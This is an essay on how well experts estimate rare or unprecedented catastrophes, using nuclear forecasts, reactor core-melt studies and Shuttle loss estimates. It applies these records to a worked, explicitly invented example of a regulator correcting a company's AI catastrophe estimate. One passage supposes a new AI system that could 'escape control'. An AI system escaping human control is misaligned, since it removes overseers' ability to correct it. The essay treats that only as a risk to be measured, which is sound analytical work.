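One question in the 1997 survey was much closer to an AI risk estimate. Participants had to estimate the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody had done so since 1945, so they had no useful frequency to start from, and such an attack could kill millions of people.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other participants |
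|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack took place by 2022. The specialists had given the lower probability, so they scored better, with an average squared error of 0.02 over 25 years compared with 0.07 for the others. However, a forecaster who had answered 0% without thinking about the question would have had a perfect score.

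A likelihood ratio is a better guide to what the outcome taught. It compares how probable each group had made the thing that happened. Treating each group's average as one forecast, the specialists gave an 89% chance of no nuclear attack and the others gave 82%, so the ratio is

0.89 / 0.82 ≈ 1.09

Someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible in 1997 should, by 2022, have put the chance that the specialists' forecast was better at 52%. If every later quarter-century were just as quiet and the same two forecasts applied to each, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the specialists' favour would take about 37 quarter-centuries, or more than 900 years.

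A nuclear attack would have been more informative, though still not decisive. The ratio would have been 0.18/0.11, or about 1.6, in favour of the others, enough to offset six quarter-centuries without an attack. An attack in the first decade would also have reversed the scores, giving the specialists an average squared error of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts, 11% and 18%, may be due to chance. With 11 specialists and 23 others, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The lack of an attack also doesn't show that both groups were too pessimistic. Even if the risk was 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of 25 years without an attack. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

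Forecasts of nuclear war varied with participants' general outlook. Those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of war than those who considered it robust, with a correlation of 0.68 for the 25-year forecasts and 0.77 for the 100-year ones. On average, specialists and non-specialists held almost the same views on deterrence. Participants' estimates of the probability of proliferation had almost no correlation with their estimates of the probability of war. An analyst who scored every proliferation forecast and corrected each person's bias would still not have known whether to raise or lower that person's estimate of nuclear war.

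The dispute over AI risk may have the same structure, since forecasters' short-run accuracy in the XPT was also almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### A correction for pessimism

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks several hundred colleagues how likely various bad events are, such as deadly violence over an election result. The group found that these experts expect far more bad events than occur, and it now publishes corrected forecasts beside the raw ones. This is the closest thing to a working version of the procedure needed to calibrate estimates of unprecedented AI risks.

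The correction comes from four earlier surveys, as Little explains in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. The surveys covered 69 clearly negative events whose outcomes were known, with about 250 forecasts per event. The average forecast probability was 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average probability was 44% and 11% of the events occurred.

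To correct a new forecast, Little fits a smooth curve to past events, showing how often events occurred at each median probability given by the experts. Little then looks up the new median on the curve. A median of 70% becomes 41% and a median of 50% becomes 14%, while very high medians hardly change. The curve's shape follows from a few events. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% occurred, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. The overall total implies that just one of the 13 events in between occurred.

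This correction drastically lowers estimates in the middle of the scale and leaves those at the top alone, so it is neither a simple shift nor a simple widening. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) offers the partial explanation that people often answer 50% when they have little information. If so, part of the correction replaces "no idea" with the base rate for alarming events, which is different from correcting a considered judgment.

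Individual forecasts need a different calibration curve from medians. Events that an individual expert rated more than 90% likely happened only 61% of the time, although very high medians were reliable. Forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and 3% of those events happened. Most AI risk estimates are also below 10%, where the correction for pessimism is much smaller than the headline figures of 45% and 22% suggest.

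The correction reduced the average squared error of the experts' medians from 0.17 to 0.10. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. But Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events that produced these scores, which makes the correction look better than it is. The outcomes are also almost certainly correlated, as Little acknowledges, because one election can decide many of them.

It is also unclear whether the errors reflect pessimism or a tendency to overestimate any striking event on a list, because the surveys included only nine neutral events. However, Little finds that the quarter of experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy were the most pessimistic and predicted barely better than chance. Specialists in American politics did best, but still overestimated the probability of the events by almost 20 percentage points.

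### The 2026 forecasts

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies the correction to new forecasts from the group's July survey of 568 political scientists. One question was whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. The corrected expert forecast was 14%, close to the 17% on Metaculus, while three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%. The curve from the earlier surveys converts a raw median of 50% to 14%, so if the curve has not changed much, the correction cut the experts' stated probability by over two thirds.

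Corrected forecasts had also agreed well with Metaculus in early 2025, when the raw ones did not. For example, the median expert gave a 51% chance that President Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026, while the median Metaculus forecaster gave 20%. The agreement after correction is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than accuracy would be, since both groups could be wrong. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 threats to democracy that Metaculus was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had occurred, including two that its forecasters had put at 13% and 7%. That is already 30%, with months left, compared with 22% for Little's 69 events, though the two sets of events are different. A correction fitted to calmer years may lower forecasts too much in a period when more of the feared events happen.

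Bright Line Watch did not correct every forecast in its survey. It asked experts to suppose that a losing candidate had refused to concede, and to estimate the chance that the winner would not be in office by the end of January. The average answer was 27%. The researchers think this is probably too high, for the same reason as the other forecasts, but they did not correct it because they had no past forecasts of that type. This question differed from the corrected ones only in form, since the experts, the survey and the election were the same. Applying the Bright Line Watch curve to AI extinction would extend it much further than its designers were willing to.

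### Many countries, one world

Geopolitical forecasts are closer in form to AI risk estimates than any measurement or projection is. People make them by judging what governments and their rivals might do, and they state them as probabilities, so an analyst doesn't have to convert the width of a range into a probability. Some steps toward an AI catastrophe also raise ordinary geopolitical questions, such as whether two countries will agree to limit the training of large models by 2030, or whether a legislature will pass a licensing law. Superforecasters' calibration on such questions is direct evidence of how well calibrated estimates for those steps are likely to be.

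The resemblance is weaker for estimates of the catastrophe itself. Much of the specialists' skill in the 25-year study was in ranking countries, such as knowing that Pakistan was more likely than Taiwan to become a nuclear power. A forecaster could rank every country correctly and still give probabilities that were all twice as high as they should have been. An estimate of AI extinction concerns one world, so there is nothing to rank and the probability only has to be roughly right. The study's evidence on whether probabilities were roughly right depends on three countries and a scale in steps of ten points.

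Question-writers also choose events that will clearly have happened or not by the tournament's closing date, and that are neither near-certain nor nearly impossible. Human extinction from AI by 2100 meets neither condition, and checking forecasts of small probabilities takes far more cases than this record contains.

The other difficulty is that 2100 is much further away than the horizons studied. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the decline in accuracy between 5 and 25 years and extended them. On these curves, border forecasts become no better than a constant answer of 50% just after 50 years, while proliferation specialists' forecasts are still better than that after 100. Each curve is based on only three horizons, so this is little more than an illustration. Still, it suggests that accuracy depends as much on the subject as on the number of years, so an analyst cannot choose a correction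 for a forecast to 2100 from its date alone.

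## How did estimates of rare accidents fare once accidents happened?

Engineers have several times estimated the probability of a disaster before anything like it had happened, and in a few cases the disaster then happened. These estimates are closer in form to AI risk estimates than anything in the earlier records, because they give a small probability for a catastrophe with few or no past cases to count. The outcomes are also more informative than the 25 years without a nuclear attack, because people kept running machines of the same kinds and could see how often they failed.

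### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its figure

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a reactor accident that might kill 3,400 people. The experts put it at about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

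In 1972 the Commission set out to calculate such risks instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then replaced the Commission, published their results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. It covers the two types of water-cooled reactor then common in the United States.

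These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting. That record was far too short to show how often a rare accident happens, so the team worked from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, for which data existed.

1. Start with something that goes wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often it happens.
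2. Draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system. It starts from the failure of the system and traces this back to broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors, whose probabilities the analyst then combines.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up all the paths that end in a melted core.

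Suppose a cooling system needs only one of its two pumps, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the system fails about 11 times as often. An analyst who doesn't think of that mistake can badly underestimate the system's failure rate, even with the right figure for each pump.

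The total came to one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the risk. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, criticises the team for presenting these low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

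### Counting core melts

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count 10 core melts in 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 1,450. They contrast this with a 2008 estimate for the United States of one per 50,000 reactor-years. The observed rate is also about 14 times the older WASH-1400 estimate and more than twice that estimate's upper bound of 3 per 10,000 reactor-years.

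Other counts of meltdowns differ. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risks, counts 11. WISE International, a campaign group, counts the four at the top level of the international accident scale, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three accidents, treating Fukushima as one and including Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a core partly melted in 1979.

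| Core melts counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 | 14 |
| Top-level meltdowns only | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 | 5.5 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| The same, up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
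| The same, Fukushima alone | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The last row is there because Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a kind of risk analysts already recognised. At Three Mile Island, the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which WASH-1400 had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. This suggests that WASH-1400 was roughly right about the accidents it considered and went wrong by leaving out others, though one accident is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

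Five of the ten core melts that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list happened before 1975, so they can't count against WASH-1400, which made its forecast that year. Most of the reactor-years came later, and the melt rate since 1975 is roughly seven or eight times the WASH-1400 figure. Their list of reactor types also shows that two of the five later melts, at Chernobyl and at a gas-cooled French plant, involved designs that WASH-1400 did not cover.

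The strictest comparison uses only water-cooled reactors in the United States. These have run for a little under 5,000 reactor-years since the study, and one core has melted. The predicted rate implies an average of about 0.25 melts over that period, so even if the prediction was exactly right, the chance of at least one melt was about one in five. Worldwide counts fit the prediction less well. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more melts in 15,000 reactor-years is 4%, and the chance of ten or more in 14,500 is less than one in 100 million.

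These misses can also be measured on the same scale as the earlier records. If the upper bound had a 5% chance of being too low, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the normalized deviation is 2.4 for the count of ten and 1.3 for the count of three. Neither would be unusual among the physical measurements that Shlyakhter studied.

Estimates of the current risk can differ even when they are based on the same ten core melts. Assuming a constant rate, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the 2011 risk at about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, and Fukushima had raised that estimate by only 8%. When they let the rate fall over time, they got 1 in 31,000, which is lower than the WASH-1400 estimate, but Fukushima had more than tripled their result. In the model they preferred, which gives recent years more weight, Fukushima raised the estimated risk tenfold.

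Some published gaps are much larger because they compare different things. SciTechDaily reports a calculation by the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry that core melts may occur every 10 to 20 years, 200 times as often as earlier estimates implied. But with about 440 reactors worldwide, the WASH-1400 rate implies a melt every 45 years. The factor of 200 must come from a much lower estimate, perhaps one for large releases of radioactivity. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) finds a gap of 100 for major accidents. For 400 reactors, past events imply one every 25 years, while safety assessments imply one every 2,500 years.

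### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Before then, NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry's report, Feynman pointed out that if the managers' figure was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

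The managers had data that contradicted their estimate. Solid-fuel rockets, which the Shuttle used as boosters, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study for NASA found a similar failure rate for the boosters, but the agency decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Officials argued that the probability of success on a crewed mission was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

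NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is one loss in about 68 flights, 1.5 times the engineers' figure and nearly 1,500 times the managers'. The chance of two or more losses was 39% under the engineers' figure and about one in a million under the managers'. The full record favours the engineers' figure by about 260,000 to 1. *Challenger* alone favoured it by nearly 800 to 1, so one accident can settle a dispute between two estimates if they are far enough apart.

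The engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. collectSPACE reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, while Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell mostly after accidents exposed those causes, and by the end it was almost ten times lower. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is therefore about right for the late Shuttle but ten times too low for the early one.

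The recalculated risks imply an expected two to three losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. If those risks were right, the chance of one loss or none was about a quarter, so the flights are consistent with the new figures but don't confirm them.

Benjamin and colleagues then excluded from the recalculation anything learned from the two accidents, to see what a detailed analysis could have found beforehand. Just before *Challenger*, the full risk was about five times what such an analysis would have given. They used this result and the histories of other rockets to write a guideline for new systems. The guideline doubles the calculated risk if designers use familiar technology and put safety first. It multiplies the risk by five for new technology developed under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety. The largest multiple, ten, is for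 extreme time pressure and comes from a single family of Soviet rockets.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Benjamin and colleagues' multiples allow for accidents missing from a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the more general possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is unsound. Their formula is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

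where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". A risk assessment supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds.

Suppose an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw, and thinks that even with a flaw the catastrophe would have only one chance in 1,000. Then

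P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would make practically no difference. A separate, independent argument would help, because both would have to fail.

Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed by starting with how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, even though lives depended on them. They conclude that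 one error per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, took about 30 steps to show that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk.

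The safety case for that collider had a flaw. It relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be alive to observe it. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument, and their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden any danger. P(not A) counts all serious flaws, including harmless ones like this, which may be the majority.

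Ord and colleagues concede that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but they say that when the stated probability is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. This effect is small for moderate probabilities, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If each forecaster's reasoning has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk of extinction is 5% when it is, the superforecaster's estimate rises to 0.84% and the expert's to only 3.2%. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of eight to a factor of four. But if the risk given unsound reasoning is 0.1%, both estimates fall. Retractions and dosing errors give some idea of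 how often people reason badly, but not of how likely extinction is when they do.

### Castle Bravo and Castle Koon

Ord and colleagues' most dramatic example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the energy from lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, which supplied much of the total. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

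Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The explosion was about two to four times as large as expected. The case shows that able scientists can overlook something crucial even when they know that a mistake would be dangerous. It can't show how often they do so, and the prediction was of the explosion's size, not the probability of a disaster.

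Bravo was one of six tests in its series. Another, Koon, took place five weeks later. Its designers expected about 1 megaton, but the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation CASTLE* (1981) lists the actual yield as 110 kilotons, about a ninth of that. The estimate was off by a much larger factor than Bravo's, but Koon's weak explosion caused no international incident, and discussions of risk rarely mention it.

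### The disasters people remember

Selection like this can make good estimates look bad. Suppose engineers correctly estimate a 1% risk of disaster for each of 1,000 technologies. About ten disasters would follow, and anyone who studied only those ten would wrongly conclude that engineers greatly underestimate danger.

The reactor and Shuttle records are less vulnerable to selection bias because they include all the years and flights without an accident. However, people may study these two technologies closely because they had accidents. If the managers' figure for the Shuttle was right, the chance of any loss in 135 flights was about one in 740, and the chance of two was about one in a million. There have never been hundreds of crewed spaceflight programmes to choose from, so selection can't explain why that estimate failed. Selection could explain why the WASH-1400 estimate looks wrong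 when three core melts are counted. If analysts had made 25 such studies, all correct, at least one would probably look this bad by chance.

NASA's earlier estimate for the Apollo programme erred in the opposite direction, by being too pessimistic. Jones reports that a NASA analysis put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator stopped such analyses because he feared the numbers could do damage. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon then succeeded, and no crew died in space. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven attempts would be about one in ten million, so the estimate was even further off than the Shuttle managers' estimate.

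But the Apollo estimate may have been reasonable when NASA made it. Jones attributes the programme's success to a strong awareness of the risk, which led to cautious designs and meticulous operations. A warning about AI that prompts similar precautions could also look much too pessimistic afterwards. The managers' confidence in the Shuttle probably made an accident more likely, since it gave them less reason to fix the boosters.

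Estimates of the risk from hazards that never occur usually can't be scored for accuracy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The collider has since run for years without one, but someone who put the chance at one in a million would have expected the same outcome.

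Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 numerical claims about hazards that could end civilisation or humanity. They mention two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. At least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000, but no outcome so far shows which. Hardly anyone will check the higher estimate unless such an accident happens, in which case people will remember the lower one as a scandal.

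Near misses can provide some evidence about the risk of a disaster before one happens. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo's proposal to include them when estimating how likely rare events are. Before *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights. Because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the design. Similar surprises in AI systems could reveal a flaw in a safety argument before a catastrophe does.

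### A number or only a direction?

The published cases don't support a single correction factor. Over the whole Shuttle programme, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5 and the managers' by a factor of nearly 1,500, although both groups were estimating the same risk. WASH-1400's estimate was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 15, depending on the count. Benjamin and colleagues' multiples of two to ten are the most usable figures, but they come mainly from rockets, and partly from a recalculation that nobody can check against many flights.

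There is better evidence that estimates tend to be too low, at least when analysts get a small probability by adding up known ways to fail. Leaving out a way to fail always lowers the total, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both involved ways to fail that analysts had left out. Estimates can also be too high because analysts left out a safeguard, as may have happened with Apollo.

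How far this applies to an AI risk estimate depends on how people arrived at it. Suppose a company lists the ways a new system could escape control, calculates a total risk of one in a million, and releases the system under pressure from competitors. Engineers have underestimated accidents most under these conditions, so the true risk is probably higher. Someone who estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe after allowing for dangers nobody has thought of has already made the correction that the company left out.

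## How much does the choice of record change the correction?

Suppose a company estimates a 0.1% chance that its new AI system will cause a catastrophe, with a 95% range that extends up to 0.3%. A regulator will allow the release only if that upper bound stays below 1% after a correction for overconfidence. These figures are invented, so the corrected bounds illustrate the arithmetic, not any real risk.

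The company passes easily without a correction, but a correction can put the bound anywhere from 0.1% to 95%, depending on which record the regulator chooses and how the regulator interprets it.

### Why the scale is log-odds

The regulator works in log-odds because widening such a small estimate in percentage points would soon produce a negative probability. On that scale, 0.1% is −6.91, 0.3% is −5.81 and the regulator's limit of 1% is −4.60.

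Widening multiplies the distance between the central estimate and the bound, which is 1.10 on this scale, by a factor k. The corrected bound in log-odds is therefore

−6.91 + 1.10k

Shifting adds the same amount to the central estimate and the bound. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed number m. The company fails if k is above 2.1 or m is above 3.4.

In the benzene example, Shlyakhter also widened the interval on a logarithmic scale, assuming that people underestimate uncertainty on that scale as much as they do for ordinary quantities. If the regulator instead widened the interval in percentage points and ignored the negative lower end, the factors from physics and population forecasts would raise the upper bound to 0.49% and 0.93%, and the company would pass both times. On the log-odds scale, it fails the second test badly. A logarithmic scale seems better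 for small probabilities because people who disagree about them usually differ by multiples, as the experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did.

### Widening

With u set to 1, the value for physical measurements, the widening factor is about 1.9, and the company's bound rises from 0.3% to 0.84%, which passes.

For population projections, u is 3. By Shlyakhter's approximate formula, a 95% range then has to extend about 8.1 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The widening factor is about 4.1 and the upper bound becomes 8.6%, so the company fails by a wide margin. If its original range was symmetrical in log-odds, the new one runs from about 1 in 94,000 to 1 in 12. For the energy projections, u is 3.4, the widening factor is 4.6 and the upper bound is 13%.

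Switching from the physics record to the population record slightly more than doubles the widening factor but makes the bound ten times as high. The factor acts as an exponent on the odds, so a modest disagreement about u leads to a large difference in the estimated risk.

The company also passes only narrowly at a u of 1. It would fail at a u of about 1.1, and Shlyakhter described the physics data only as fitting a u of about 1. In Bailey's larger collection of measurements, the result depends on the kind of measurement. With the 95% figures for medical trials, particle physics and nuclear physics, the bound is 0.71%, 0.79% and 0.94%, all just within the limit. The figure for seven physical constants raises it to 5.4%, and the one for interlaboratory comparisons raises it to 14%, slightly more than the energy projections do. A regulator who decided to use "the record of physical measurements"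 would still have to choose which measurements, and that choice could determine whether the company passes.

### What the old ranges meant

These factors for energy and population depend on Shlyakhter's assumption that the forecasters meant their low–high ranges to have a 68% chance of containing the truth. If they meant 95%, every miss is about twice as large when measured in standard deviations, and the widening factor for energy rises from 4.6 to 8.9.

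The company's bound then goes from 13% to 95%, even though the forecasts and outcomes behind both figures are the same. A 95% range that extends to a 95% chance of catastrophe is almost uninformative, and no regulator could use it to compare one system with another.

| What the forecasters meant by low–high | Bound from population record | Bound from energy record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
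| 68% | 8.6% | 13% |
| 95% | 88% | 95% |

The company fails on every reading of what the forecasters meant, so a regulator has to choose between the readings only if it wants to know how much safer the system must become. One reading gives a bound of 2.1%, which is fairly close to the limit, and another gives 88%, which is far above it.

Widening also penalizes cautious estimators. Suppose three companies all estimate a 0.1% risk but state upper bounds of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%. The population factor raises these bounds to 1.7%, 8.6% and 44%. The company that admitted the most uncertainty gets by far the highest corrected bound, although it may have needed the least correction. A widening factor is fair only to people who are about as overconfident as the forecasters in the record. A regulator who applied one factor to everybody would give companies a reason to state narrow ranges.

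### Shifting for underestimated AI progress

The XPT results suggest a shift instead. The Forecasting Research Institute reports average probabilities for the four AI results of 9.7% from superforecasters and 24.6% from domain experts. These averages would have been about 50% if the forecasts had been neither too high nor too low.

Moving the superforecasters' 9.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by 0.903/0.097, or about 9.3. Moving the experts' 24.6% to 50% multiplies them by about 3.1. The superforecasters' multiplier raises the company's bound to 2.7% and its central estimate to 0.92%, so the company fails. The experts' multiplier raises the bound to 0.91%, so the company passes.

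Todd found the same order in the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating AI most and experts somewhat less. The regulator therefore has to decide which group the company's analysts resemble. A multiplier based on superforecasters' 2022 forecasts may also be out of date.

Even the averaging method, which few people would think to argue about, can change whether the company passes. The Institute averages percentages. If the regulator instead averages the log-odds of the same four forecasts, the experts' multiplier rises from 3.1 to 3.5 and the bound rises from 0.91% to 1.05%, so the company fails.

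The four results may amount to a single surprise, so a cautious regulator might apply only half the superforecasters' shift in log-odds. That multiplies the odds by 3.1 and gives a bound of 0.91%, the same as the full correction for experts.

All of these corrections depend on the assumptions that faster AI progress means higher risk and that the odds of catastrophe should rise by the same multiple as the odds of a high test score. The first assumption is plausible, but there is no good reason to believe the second. A forecaster's underestimate of the chance of a high mathematics score does not show how far, if at all, they underestimated the chance of catastrophe.

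The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's estimates allow a more direct conversion. They imply that becoming certain of rapid progress raises the estimated risk from about 6% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.7 and puts the company's bound at 0.52%. This conversion relies on the panel's untested judgment about how speed affects risk, but multiplying the odds by 9.3 doesn't account for that effect at all.

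### AI forecasts that needed little correction

Other forecasts of AI progress lead to a much smaller correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, forecasters expected 88% and the best system scored 80.9%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of general computer use and by 20 on a cybersecurity test.

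The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. These questions are unusually close to the company's estimate because they concern danger as well as ability. The median forecast chance of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

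The three forecasts average 52%. Moving that to 50%, as with the XPT, multiplies the odds by about 0.9 and gives a bound of 0.28%, which is almost no correction. However, 50% is a questionable target here because these are probabilities of yes-or-no events, while the XPT figures described where a result fell within a forecast. Someone with perfect foresight would have given all three events 100%. If the events were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance that all three would happen, so the outcome is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

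The people surveyed were also unusual. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. An analyst who puts the risk at 0.1% probably expected less of AI than they did, so may need a larger correction.

Even these forecasters missed in both directions on AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined yearly revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI concludes that they were mostly right about benchmark scores but had mixed results on risks and real-world effects, which are the forecasts a regulator concerned with harm would use.

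### Shifting down for overestimated threats

Geopolitical forecasts can justify lowering the company's bound. Over 25 years, the forecasters studied by Tetlock and colleagues gave nuclear proliferation an average probability of about 18%, and it happened in 12% of cases. Subtracting six percentage points from 0.1% would give a negative probability, so the regulator has to convert the error into odds again. Going from 18% to 12% multiplies the odds by 0.62, and applying that factor lowers the bound to 0.19%.

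The correction depends on the forecast period. Over ten years the average forecast was about right, which leaves the bound at 0.3%. Over five years it was roughly twice the true rate, which lowers the bound to 0.15%. If Iran had also tested a weapon, the 25-year correction would give a bound of 0.27%. The same study's forecasts of border changes were three points too low over 25 years, and using that error instead raises the bound to 0.36%.

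The political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch overestimated threats to American democracy by more. Their forecasts averaged 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. Correcting for that difference multiplies the odds by 0.34 and reduces the company's bound to 0.10%, the same as its original central estimate. But their individual forecasts below 10%, which are closer to the company's 0.1%, were less exaggerated and give a bound of 0.18%.

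None of the geopolitical corrections changes the verdict, since the company passed without any correction. They would matter if the original bound were slightly above the limit. For example, a regulator who wanted to approve a system with a stated bound of 1.5% could lower that bound to 0.9% by using the 25-year proliferation record.

### Ten core melts, many corrections

The records of rare accidents give the widest spread. The ten core melts that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count imply a rate about 14 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1975 estimate. Multiplying the company's odds by 14 raises its bound to 4.0%, which is too high to pass.

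The regulator could instead compare the same ten melts with later safety assessments. The average estimate for five American plants in 1990 was 8.9 per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies a multiplier of about 8 and a bound of 2.3%. A 2008 estimate of 2 per 100,000 implies a multiplier of about 34 and a bound of 9.4%. The second comparison is unfair to the 2008 analysts, who were describing improved reactors. *General Conclusions* gives a gap of 10 to 100 between the observed rate and the rates in safety assessments, which puts the bound between 2.9% and 23%.

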